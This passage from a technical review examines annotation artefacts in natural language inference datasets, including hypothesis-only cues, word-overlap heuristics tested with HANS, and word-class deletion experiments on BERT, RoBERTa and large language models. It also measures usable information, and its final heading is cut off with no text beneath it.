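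Talman and colleagues write that 90% of the contradictory hypotheses in SNLI contain *sleep* or a variant of it, an often-quoted figure that is implausible. They mention Poliak and colleagues' work in the same passage, but Poliak and colleagues report the reverse percentage, which is how many of the hypotheses containing a given word are contradictions. It is 88% for *sleeping*, 91% for *asleep* and 95% for *sleeps*, or about 90% for the three together. Few contradictions are about sleeping. In Gururangan and colleagues' count, *sleeping* is one of the five words most typical of SNLI contradictions, and none of the five appears in more than 3.2% of them.

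### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues trained their network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The margin on the development data was 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MNLI, the only two of the ten for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. One would expect this if writing hypotheses that way creates cues to the label.

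The other four successes are harder to interpret. One dataset, SPR, has hypotheses such as *Experts were sentient* and *The campaign was sentient*. A reader can tell without a premise that the first is probably true and the second probably false. The network scored 86.6% on the test data, above the best published result for systems that were also given the premises. In another dataset, FN+, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, which often produced broken English such as *That is the way the system creations*. The network apparently learned to treat bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment. Of 50 sampled hypotheses that it correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

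A hypothesis-only score can therefore reflect annotators' habits, flaws in the text or world knowledge. Using world knowledge is reasonable, but it isn't inference from the premise. On MNLI, the word lists point mainly to annotators' habits, but nobody has worked out how much of RoBERTa's 62.0% comes from knowing which sentences are likely to be true.

### Measuring how far a word predicts a label

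Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(label) ) ]

A PMI of zero means that the word carries no information about the label. If a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, 450 of them labeled contradiction, and each label covers a third of the pairs in the dataset, the word's PMI with contradiction is log(0.45 / 0.333), or about 0.30 with natural logarithms. A word that occurs only in contradictions has the maximum PMI, log 3, or about 1.10.

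A word that occurs just once also reaches the maximum, because its single occurrence has to fall under some label. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, preferred a significance test that takes the number of occurrences into account. For a dataset with three balanced labels, it is:

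*z* = (*p* − 1/3) / √( (1/3)(2/3) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs and *p* is the share of those occurrences that carry the label in question. The denominator is the amount by which *p* would typically stray from one third by chance. For the invented word:

*z* = (0.45 − 0.333) / √(0.222 / 1,000) = 0.1167 / 0.0149 ≈ 7.8

With 9 contradictions among 20 occurrences, *p* and the PMI would be the same, but *z* would be only 1.1. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, so they needed a strict threshold to avoid flagging words by chance. They set it at a *z* of about 5, which limits the risk of even one false alarm across the whole vocabulary to 1%.

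Very many words exceeded it, including ordinary ones such as *for* and *to* (neutral) and *there* and *near* (entailment). But a word can have a high *z* and still reveal little about the label. A word that occurs 100,000 times crosses the threshold if 34.1% of its occurrences carry one label instead of 33.3%.

Even so, the words with the highest scores seemed to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. The average predicted probability of contradiction was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* for contradiction than for the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 14.7 points for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

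A bigger dataset from the same writers would not remove the link between words and labels. In a simplified case with two labels, suppose that a writer initially uses a word equally often under both, but rejects and replaces a proportion *r* of the drafts in which it appears under the "wrong" one. Among the remaining sentences that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is 1 / (2 − *r*), so rejecting half of those drafts raises it from 50% to 67%. Collecting more sentences does not change that share and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

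### Whether every such correlation is spurious

Gardner and colleagues treat all of these correlations as artefacts. They argue that understanding a sentence requires combining its words, so no word should predict the label by itself in a proper test of understanding. They apply this even to *amazing* in a film review, since a reviewer can always write that a film was anything but amazing.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that hardly any language data could meet this standard. For *delicious* to carry no information about whether a restaurant review is favourable, dissatisfied customers would have to write *not delicious* as often as satisfied ones write *delicious*. They don't, and careless annotation isn't the cause.

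He proposes asking how changing the word would affect the label. Suppose that *pizza* predicts favourable reviews because the reviewers happen to like pizza. Replacing *pizza* with *sushi* in *the pizza was amazing* leaves the review favourable, so the correlation is spurious and would probably disappear with other reviewers. Replacing *amazing* with *greasy* makes the review unfavourable, so that correlation reflects what the word means. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge of the task, because they can't be separated by any statistic computed from the words and labels.

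By this standard, the cues in NLI are of different kinds. *Cat* is like *pizza* because it predicts contradiction only as a result of SNLI having so many photos of dogs, and a different set of photos would remove the correlation. Negation is more like *amazing*, since adding *not* to a hypothesis often does change the label. Eisenstein points out that neither his criterion nor Gardner and colleagues' gives any reason to single out negation, even though its discovery helped start the discussion of these cues. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words that the label partly depends on.

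Negation can matter to an inference, but that does not justify the strength of its link with contradiction in MNLI. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. A model that reads *not* as a sign of contradiction has therefore learned something about crowd workers.

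### Easy and hard items

To see how much full NLI models rely on the cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then tested three of the best models of the time, all of which predated BERT and took both sentences as input.

| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MNLI easy | MNLI hard |
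|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap between easy and hard pairs is large, but easy pairs might also be easier for a model that reasons properly, since a plain negation or a move from *dog* to *animal* is a simple inference. They also warn that the hard pairs still contain artefacts. Once the contradictions identifiable from *no* are removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a misleading cue.

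The gap is smaller for transformers. In Nie and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa scored 84.7% on the hard part of SNLI and 92.6% on the full test set, a difference of 8 points, compared with 14 for DIIN. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that when the premise is missing, BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on whole MNLI pairs are no more accurate than always predicting the most common label. Input without a premise is unfamiliar to these models, so this result does not show that they ignore cues in the hypothesis when both sentences are present.

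Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether easy pairs lose less accuracy than hard ones when their nouns are deleted, using large language models and a simple hypothesis-only classifier that scored 54.3% on MNLI. Among the three models that coped best with damaged MNLI pairs, easy pairs lost 7.5 points less than hard pairs in OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 less in OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 less in Qwen3.8-27B. When only nouns and verbs remained, and most of the cue words were gone, easy pairs in these models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones. This reversal is hard to explain if easy pairs are simply easier. In GPT-4o, however, easy pairs lost 9.2 points more than hard ones when the nouns were deleted.

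Even where the pattern holds, it explains only part of the remaining accuracy. OLMo 3 32B lost 17.5 points overall without nouns, which, given the sizes of the two groups, means it lost roughly 14 points on easy pairs and 22 on hard ones. It scored 87.4% on intact hard pairs, so it must still have labelled about two thirds of them correctly without nouns, even though the hypothesis-only classifier got all of them wrong. A stronger classifier would have found more cues and moved some of these pairs into the easy group, but probably not most of them.

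### Why the cues survive noun deletion

Deleting nouns removes some cues, such as *animal*, *instrument* and *cat*. It usually also removes *nobody* and *nothing*, which English taggers tend to class as nouns. But *no*, *not*, *never*, *some*, *because*, *most*, *popular* and *sleeping* remain.

In the random sample of noun-less MNLI pairs that BERT labelled correctly, some hypotheses no longer make sense but still contain a typical cue for the correct label. One contradictory hypothesis has become *and Japanese have no between them*, which still contains *no*, and a neutral one has become *you away from your because it is more important to you*, which still contains *because*.

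RTE fits this account only in part. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's hypothesis-only classifier scored 47.7% there, which is below chance. With no hypothesis cues to rely on, the encoders should fall to chance when content words are removed, and without nouns they almost did. But in the same 2026 experiments, RoBERTa-base kept 85% of its above-chance performance on RTE without verbs, which hypothesis cues cannot explain. It must have been using something else, perhaps the words that the two sentences share.

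The hypothesis cues in SNLI and MNLI don't carry over to ANLI, whose writers had to fool a model. RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses does no better than chance on ANLI. But ANLI has cues of its own. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone, including ANLI's, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. In the second and third rounds, that is within three points of the model that also had the premises.

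RoBERTa lost most of its margin above chance in ANLI's second round when nouns were removed, so cues in the hypothesis are not enough to protect a model from deletion. Either ANLI's cues are largely in the nouns, or the model trained on whole pairs did not rely on them. The explanation therefore holds only if the dataset has cues in words that survive the deletion and the model uses those cues. MNLI clearly meets the first condition.

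### Adverbs and negation

If negation words are the strongest cues in MNLI, deleting them should lower accuracy. The deletion experiments come close to testing this when they remove adverbs, because the tagger counts *not*, *n't* and *never* as adverbs. The coarse classes come from *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset* (2011), which merged the finer tags of existing corpora into twelve and kept the negation words with the adverbs. Under the newer scheme in Universal Dependencies' *POS tags*, *not* counts as a particle, so deleting adverbs would have left it in place.

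This may be why each deleted adverb lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI nearly four times as much as each deleted noun. Adverbs such as *not* and *never* could matter more to an inference than the nouns do, though *really* and *already* are unlikely to.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results support the same conclusion. The table gives the range of retained shares for the four open models they tested without fine-tuning on NLI. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

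| Change to both sentences | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns deleted | 47–70 | 14–29 |
| Verbs deleted | 66–79 | 49–60 |
| Adjectives deleted | 77–82 | 64–72 |
| Adverbs deleted | 73–77 | 82–84 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 30–38 | 8–23 |
| Only nouns, verbs and adjectives kept | 46–55 | 18–34 |
| Only nouns, verbs and adverbs kept | 49–59 | 9–28 |

For all four models, adverbs were the only class of content words whose deletion did more harm on MNLI than on ANLI. In the last three rows, restoring adjectives to sentences of nouns and verbs helped on both datasets, but restoring adverbs raised the retained share by 19 to 24 points on MNLI and by only 1 to 5 on ANLI.

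Part of the contrast may come from how many adverbs each dataset contains. Talman and colleagues counted about 0.6 adverbs per hypothesis in MNLI, compared with roughly 0.3 in the first two rounds of ANLI and 0.4 in the third. *No* does not fit the pattern either, because it is a determiner, and deleting determiners left these models with 91% to 93% of their performance on both datasets.

The more serious difficulty is that negation is also legitimate evidence for the label. The premise *The museum closes on Mondays* contradicts the hypothesis *The museum never closes*. Without *never*, the hypothesis becomes *The museum closes*, which follows from the premise. A perfect reader would now answer "entailment" and be marked wrong, because the label is still "contradiction". We should therefore expect a large loss of accuracy after adverb deletion both from a model that understands *never* and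 from one that uses it only as a crude signal.

A model may well use a word as a shortcut and also process it properly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models complete prompts such as *An animal that is not an amphibian is a* with one word. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, yet inserting the negation shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time. They traced many of the errors to later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept and outweighed earlier components that had handled *not* correctly. The task is not NLI, but the result shows that a shortcut and proper processing can coexist.

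To separate them on MNLI, someone would have to delete only the negation words and compare pairs in which negation decides the label with pairs in which it occurs but does not decide the label. None of the deletion studies has done this. The closest is Perez and colleagues' experiment with 16 logical words, which does not isolate the effect of negation.

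## Second explanation: models match the remaining words of the two sentences

Cues in the hypothesis cannot explain all of the encoders' correct predictions on pairs without nouns. The best hypothesis-only model on MNLI, a RoBERTa-large, scored 62.0%. The smaller RoBERTa-base scored 72.9% on pairs without nouns, and 77.5% when Talman and colleagues had also deleted the nouns from its training data. The second figure is the fairer comparison, because both models were then tested on the same kind of input they were trained on. The gap is more than 15 points, even though the hypothesis-only model's input included the nouns of the hypotheses and RoBERTa-base's did not.

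MNLI's writers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise, so the premise alone gives almost no information about the label. The extra accuracy that the premise provides must therefore come from some relation between the two damaged sentences. The simplest possible explanation is that models match the remaining words and tend to predict entailment when much of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

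Large language models show the same gap on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report both conditions for six models, which kept 47% to 70% of their above-chance performance without nouns but only 17% to 39% without the premise. On ANLI, five of the six did better with the intact hypothesis alone than with both sentences without their nouns. RoBERTa-large did too, scoring 49.7% on the first round when trained on hypotheses alone and 43.7% when trained on pairs without nouns. So if models do match the remaining words, this helps them mainly on MNLI.

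### Matching in a pair without nouns

Deleting a word class leaves most of these matches intact. When the nouns are removed from both sentences, for example, a verb or adjective that the sentences share usually remains in both. In Talman and colleagues' 2021 experiments, BERT correctly labelled a pair without nouns whose premise begins *The other is retrospective* and continues *intended to help those who review to assess the of completed*. The hypothesis is *It is made to help the assess the of the*.

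Eight of the ten words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise, in much the same order, and *made* roughly corresponds to *intended*. If a model had learned that entailed hypotheses tend to repeat the premise, it could predict "entailment" without information about what is retrospective or who needs help.

Matching can also involve words that are related but not identical. In a contradictory pair from the same sample, the premise is *The intends that with appropriate in developing this* and the hypothesis is *The discourages to consult with any*. The sentences share only *the* and *with*, but *discourages* clashes with *intends*. Detecting the clash requires some knowledge of what the words mean, so this is not purely surface matching. Other pairs have almost nothing to match, such as the entailed pair *The, or Where the?* and *The of saving*, which share only *the*.

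*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measures how well overlap predicts the label on intact pairs. It uses a language model to propose patterns in MNLI as short programs that return true or false for each pair. One program checks whether the number of different words that the sentences share is more than half the length of the shorter sentence. Of the pairs that pass, 54% are entailments, and they include 39% of all entailments in the sample. With balanced labels, these figures imply that about 27% of the remaining pairs are entailments. A classifier that answered "entailment" whenever a pair passed and otherwise always chose one of the other two labels would be about 41% accurate.

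That is only 8 points above chance, so simple overlap would have to work together with other cues, some of which also depend on both sentences. When exactly one of the two sentences contains *never*, *none*, *nothing* or *nowhere*, the label is contradiction 73% of the time. When the hypothesis is more than one and a half times as long as the premise, the label is neutral 60% of the time. Each pattern covers less than a tenth of the pairs with its label, but both can partly remain after nouns are deleted.

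### Three heuristics and the HANS test

The best-known evidence that encoders use overlap comes from intact sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for three heuristics, each a special case of the one before. Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 10,000 pairs per heuristic, and the heuristic gives the wrong answer for half of them. The table shows how BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, did on that half.

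| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Example where this is wrong | BERT accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | *The doctor was paid by the actor* → *The doctor paid the actor* | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | *The doctor near the actor danced* → *The actor danced* | 4% |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | *If the artist slept, the actor ran* → *The artist slept* | 16% |

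HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. BERT nearly always predicted entailment. It scored between 95% and 99% where the heuristics give the right answer, but it was wrong every time McCoy and colleagues swapped subject and object, as in *The senators mentioned the artist* and *The artist mentioned the senators*.

The sentences are not too hard for people. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well on both labels, which suggests that they were not using the heuristics.

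McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the model. In MNLI's training set they found 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in *I don't care* and *I care*, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. The strict heuristic applies only when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Just 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs (0.6%) fit that description, so the strict heuristic can't account for much of a model's accuracy on MNLI. Only a looser version that responds to the degree of overlap could explain more of it.

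McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on all parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT evidently doesn't need the strict heuristics to do well on intact MNLI pairs. But what it learned was partly specific to the sentence types in its training data. When the added data left out entailed passives, such as *The authors were supported by the tourists* paired with *The tourists supported the authors*, BERT got all of these pairs wrong.

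### What later models score

BERT-base still does badly on HANS in recent replications. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 52% over ten training runs, with BERT predicting entailment for 94.7% of the pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava also got 52% for BERT-base, but 74.5% for RoBERTa-base. Min and colleagues measured 82% for GPT-4o and quote 75% for ChatGPT-3.5, both larger models that had no fine-tuning on NLI. Neither is a current model, so today's may well score higher.

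RoBERTa-base depends on the overlap heuristic much less than BERT-base does. If this heuristic kept accuracy high without nouns, BERT-base should cope better with the deletion, but deleting nouns or verbs left both models with the same share of their MNLI performance. This is evidence against a crude rule that high overlap means entailment. It is weaker evidence against matching in general, since RoBERTa's comparison of words may also depend on their order and meaning. A more direct test would be to retrain BERT on HANS-like data and then delete the nouns from its test pairs, but neither group has reported doing this.

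### Cues that neither sentence carries alone

A model can also combine words from one sentence with completely dissimilar words from the other. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) fine-tuned BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.10% accuracy. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs the hypothesis-only model got wrong. With both full sentences, BERT scored 88.28%.

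One of those pairs has the premise *A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera* and the hypothesis *The young boy is crying*. From the hypothesis alone, BERT predicted entailment. When the word *camera* was added, it correctly predicted contradiction. Feng and colleagues looked up the training pairs that this version of BERT represented most similarly, and found contradictions in which a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis. The model had apparently learned that people near cameras tend to smile, or at least that SNLI's writers often described them as crying to create a contradiction.

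Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because *camera* seems useless to a human reader. This is debatable, since someone who had read a few thousand of these captions might well make the same guess. In their other example, the added word *train* has a fairly sensible connection to the hypothesis, *A boy is playing with toys*. The result also doesn't apply directly to noun deletion, which would remove *camera* and *train*. In the first pair, however, noun deletion would leave *smiling* in the premise and *crying* in the hypothesis, which together are a better clue than *camera*.

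Feng and colleagues also constructed a dataset to show how well a cue of this kind can hide. They put a code word in front of each SNLI sentence, choosing A, C or E for the premise and B, D or F for the hypothesis. The combination gives the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
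| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. Suppose that the nine combinations are equally common. A third of the hypotheses with B are then entailments, a third contradictions and a third neutral, so B on its own tells a classifier nothing. Its pointwise mutual information with entailment is zero:

PMI(B, entailment) = log [ (1/9) / ( (1/3) × (1/3) ) ] = log 1 = 0

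For A and B together, it has the highest possible value:

PMI(A and B, entailment) = log [ (1/9) / ( (1/9) × (1/3) ) ] = log 3

In the most extreme version, the sentences contain only the code words. A classifier must see both the premise and the hypothesis to beat chance, but it can then label every pair correctly without doing any inference.

A low hypothesis-only score, such as the 47.7% on RTE, therefore does not prove that a dataset lacks cues. Automatic searches can also miss cues that depend on both sentences. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a search on MNLI that did not propose lexical overlap in any of its variants, because its word statistics covered only one sentence at a time. Ravuru and Srivastava's search did find overlap, because its programs could compare the premise with the hypothesis.

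### The evidence from deletion

Talman and colleagues checked in 2021 whether overlap could explain their results. They counted the words that premises and hypotheses shared in the original MNLI test set and in each damaged version, and compared the totals with BERT's accuracy. Overlap fell in some versions, including the one without nouns, but they saw no clear correlation between overlap and accuracy and concluded that BERT was using other cues.

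This is a weak test of matching. It compares only about 15 test sets, and each deletion changes much more than the overlap. Deleting adverbs, for example, removes *not* and *never*. A bigger problem is that the test uses total overlap, whereas matching works only if entailed pairs share more words than other pairs do. Suppose every pair in one test set shares three words, while in another the entailed pairs share five and all the others share two. If the three labels are equally common, the average is three in both sets, but a model can use overlap to find the entailments only in the second. A set could therefore lose half its overlap and be just as easy for a model that matches words, as long as the difference between labels remained.

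In 2022, Talman and colleagues examined individual sentence pairs from MRPC, which tests paraphrase detection rather than inference. RoBERTa-base correctly labelled 82% of the pairs with their nouns removed. Using PPDB, a large database of paraphrases, they found that 76% of these correctly labelled pairs still contained two words that paraphrase each other. They suggest that such words could have guided the model.

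The paper does not give the corresponding figure for the pairs that RoBERTa got wrong, and without it this one means little. If 76% of those pairs also contained a paraphrase, then RoBERTa was equally accurate with and without one, and there is no sign that paraphrases helped. If only 40% did, its accuracy was about 90% on pairs with a paraphrase and 65% on pairs without, which would be decent evidence for matching. The two labels also need separate figures, because a leftover paraphrase should make a matching model more accurate on pairs that are true paraphrases and less accurate on the rest.

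Shuffling provides another check, since it changes only the order of the words. If a model matched words regardless of order, its score would barely fall after shuffling but would fall much more when the matching words were removed. RoBERTa-base shows this pattern on STS-B, where it rates how similar two sentences are. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, its score fell from 89.9 to 85.2 with shuffled words and to 55.8 without nouns. The six large language models showed the opposite pattern on MNLI. They all kept less of their performance after shuffling (32% to 52%) than without nouns, so their accuracy on pairs without nouns can't come from order-free matching alone.

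The results for encoders fit the matching explanation better. Talman and colleagues cite experiments by Thang Pham and others in which BERT-based classifiers stayed fairly accurate on GLUE tasks after the words were shuffled, apparently in part because they could still compare the words of the two sentences. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, a model called DA, which aligns the words of premise and hypothesis but has no information about their order, scored 72% on intact MNLI pairs, so matching can evidently produce fairly high accuracy on MNLI when no words are missing. It seems to help very little on ANLI, where RoBERTa-large scored 35.5%, 33.8% and 36.0% on the three rounds after shuffling, barely above chance, even though all the words were still there.

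### A test on individual pairs

A better test would measure how much of the hypothesis recurs in the premise for every noun-less pair, and compare pairs with the same gold label. If a model relies on matching, its accuracy should rise with overlap among entailed pairs and fall with overlap among neutral and contradictory ones. The fall would be stronger evidence than the rise, because accuracy would rise for all three labels if pairs with high overlap were just easier. The analysis would also have to account for sentence length and the predictions of a hypothesis-only classifier, since both are related to overlap.

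Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's comparison of easy and hard pairs could be reused to test this explanation by replacing their hypothesis-only classifier with one that uses only the overlap between the two sentences. They mention overlap as a possible reason GPT-4o and the other hosted models showed no consistent advantage on MNLI's easy pairs, but they did not test this.

Editing the damaged pairs would come closer to showing cause and effect. In the example about the retrospective something, one could change *assess* to *evaluate* in the premise only. This reduces the overlap but barely changes the remaining meaning, so a drop in the predicted probability of entailment would suggest that the model matches identical words. Ravuru and Srivastava edited intact MNLI pairs to remove overlap, and both BERT and RoBERTa became less likely to predict entailment. The deletion studies have not included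 this test on pairs without nouns.

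## Third explanation: enough meaning survives or can be guessed

A pair without nouns may still make enough sense for a model to label it without the tricks that both explanations so far assume. Deleting the nouns from MNLI leaves about 55% of the content words, and these carry part of the meaning. A model pre-trained on billions of words of ordinary text may also be able to infer what is missing, and fine-tuning on damaged pairs gives it almost 400,000 examples to learn from. If so, some of the remaining accuracy comes from ordinary inference on incomplete evidence.

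### What a reader can still work out

In one of the noun-less pairs that BERT correctly labelled as entailment, the premise contains the words *is set up by his and then ambushed by a hostile named*, and the hypothesis is *is out to get him*. The remaining words *set up*, *ambushed* and *hostile* are nearly enough to infer the label. A reader only has to guess who is out to get him, and the ambusher is the obvious candidate.

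The entailed pair *The, or Where the?* and *The of saving* has nothing like this. BERT labelled it correctly, but possibly by chance. Suppose BERT could work out the labels of some noun-less pairs and guessed the rest at random. To reach 69.8% accuracy, it would have to work out 55% of the labels and would guess another 15% correctly. About a fifth of its correct answers would then be due to chance, or two of the nine in the published sample. So a few unreadable pairs among the correct ones don't prove that BERT relied on artefacts.

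Deletion also removes some information that a model can't recover. The premise *The dog is outside* entails *The animal is outside*, is neutral with respect to *The poodle is outside*, and contradicts *The cat is outside* if both sentences describe the same scene. Without nouns, all three pairs become *The is outside* and *The is outside*. A model has to give them all the same label, so it can be right about only one.

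### Guessing the missing word

In 2022, Talman and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa-base could fill such gaps. They replaced the first noun in each sentence of MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, with a blank and had the model predict the missing word, once with the rest of the sentence intact and once with all the other nouns deleted. They then repeated the test with verbs. Their example is a review that calls a film *an unclassifiably awful study in self - and audience-abuse*, which becomes *An unclassifiably awful ___ in and* in the damaged version.

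| Word to predict | Rest of the sentence intact | Other words of the same class deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First noun | 34.1% | 14.7% |
| First verb | 66.4% | 31.1% |

The deletion more than halved RoBERTa's success rate, but the model still recovered about one noun in seven and almost a third of the verbs. The verbs may have been easier to recover partly because the tagger counts common words such as *is* and *has* as verbs. Talman and colleagues conclude that gap filling could partly explain the high scores on damaged MRPC pairs.

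RoBERTa could almost never restore the full original text, because an average MNLI pair loses about eight nouns and the model guesses only about one in seven correctly. But predicting the label may require only the rough kind of word that is missing. For example, *To be sure, not all are* contradicts *Every single is a* as long as the missing nouns are the same in both sentences. The masked-word test would also count *reporter* as an error if the original word was *journalist*, although few NLI labels depend on the difference. In this respect, 14.7% understates what RoBERTa can recover.

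In another respect, the test is too easy because its blanks show where words are missing, which deletion does not do. Success at filling blanks also doesn't show that a fine-tuned model does anything similar when it labels a sentence pair.

Some apparent guessing is also copying from the other sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis masked one content word per item and had Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger model, guess it from the remaining text. On tasks with two sentences, it got 43% to 70% of the words right when they could also occur in the other sentence, and 23% to 35% when they could not. Word-class deletion prevents this copying because it removes the nouns from both sentences.

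### Learning the task without nouns

Scores from models fine-tuned on damaged data are better evidence for this explanation. When Talman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on pairs without nouns, it scored 73.4% on noun-less pairs and 80.7% on intact ones. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned the same way, scored 77.5% and 85.6%. Restoring the nouns at test time raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points, even though the fine-tuning data contained no nouns.

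Cues in the hypothesis cannot explain this gain. Neither model could have learned to associate *cat* with contradiction during fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning data never paired the word with a label. The models must have applied what they had learned about nouns in pre-training to a task they had learned from other words. This is consistent with fine-tuning teaching a fairly general way of comparing two sentences. The comparison could still be shallow, because the restored nouns also give a model more words to match.

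Pretraining on next-sentence prediction doesn't seem to be necessary, although Talman and colleagues thought it might have helped BERT. RoBERTa was pretrained without it, yet lost only 2.2 points when its training pairs had no nouns, while BERT lost 3.0.

Models score better on pairs without nouns after training on damaged data, which fits this explanation and the artefact explanation equally well. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried something similar with large language models by putting five damaged examples in the prompt. This did not help, though five examples may be too few.

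### How much usable information is left

Accuracy is a crude measure of how much information the remaining words carry. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 95% on an intact pair but 50% after deletion, with 25% for each of the other two labels. It is right both times, although it has lost much of its evidence.

Shannon's standard measure of information has a different drawback. Encrypting a text leaves all of its information in place, but no ordinary model could use it. Yilun Xu and colleagues therefore proposed usable information, or V-information, which depends on a family of models, V. In NLI, V might be everything that BERT can learn to compute through fine-tuning. The information that the sentences *X* provide about the label *Y* is:

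*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

The two terms on the right are the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any model *f* in the family can achieve without the sentences and with them:

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) = min over *f* of E[ −log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*) ]

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* of E[ −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) ]

Here ∅ is an empty input and E is the average over the data. Researchers fine-tune one model on empty inputs and another on the sentences, then compare the probabilities the two models give to the correct labels. With three equally common labels, the sentences can provide at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In the example above, the intact pair provides log₂(0.95 / 0.333) ≈ 1.51 bits and the damaged pair provides log₂(0.50 / 0.333) ≈ 0.58 bits, a loss of more than 60% that accuracy would not show.

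Under this definition, a guess at a missing noun adds no information about the label beyond what the remaining words contain. It can only turn that information into a form the model can use.

In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) applied the measure to altered versions of SNLI. The table shows the average number of bits each version provided to a BERT-base model fine-tuned on it.

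| What the model receives | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, intact | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| The hypothesis without its premise | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| The premise without its hypothesis | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

A negative figure means that the model did slightly worse with the input than without it. Averaged over the labels, shuffled pairs kept 94% of the usable information, the hypothesis alone 48% and the shared words 25%. So nearly all the information BERT can use in SNLI lies in which words are present, and about half of it is unavailable without the premise. This is consistent with the view that individual words carry much of the relevant meaning, although the words include cues such as *nobody* and *sleeping*. Ethayarajh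 and colleagues did not delete word classes from SNLI, so they give no figure for pairs without nouns.

O'Connor and Andreas did delete word classes, but they studied next-word prediction. They damaged a stretch of 512 tokens, left the text after it intact and calculated how much of the stretch's usable information was lost. Keeping only the nouns reduces the first sentence of their sample text to *Pierre Vinken years board director Nov.*, while keeping only the function words leaves little more than *61*, *the*, *as*, *a* and *29*.

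O'Connor and Andreas found that, for predictions within 256 tokens of the damaged text, keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the information, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. (Their abstract gives the loss for nouns as under 15%.) Keeping only function words removed considerably more. For predictions further on, models given only the content words did better than models given the full text. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text made it harder for the models to overfit, or learn accidental details of the training data.

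Content words are also enough for most of BERT's performance on MNLI. When training and test pairs kept only their nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, BERT retained 85% of its above-chance performance. But nouns matter much less here than in next-word prediction. BERT retained 79% when only the nouns were removed, and 56% when only nouns and verbs remained. Nouns indicate an article's topic, which greatly helps a language model predict its vocabulary. An NLI label depends on how two sentences about the same topic differ, which an adjective or *not* can often show.

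### Text with invented words

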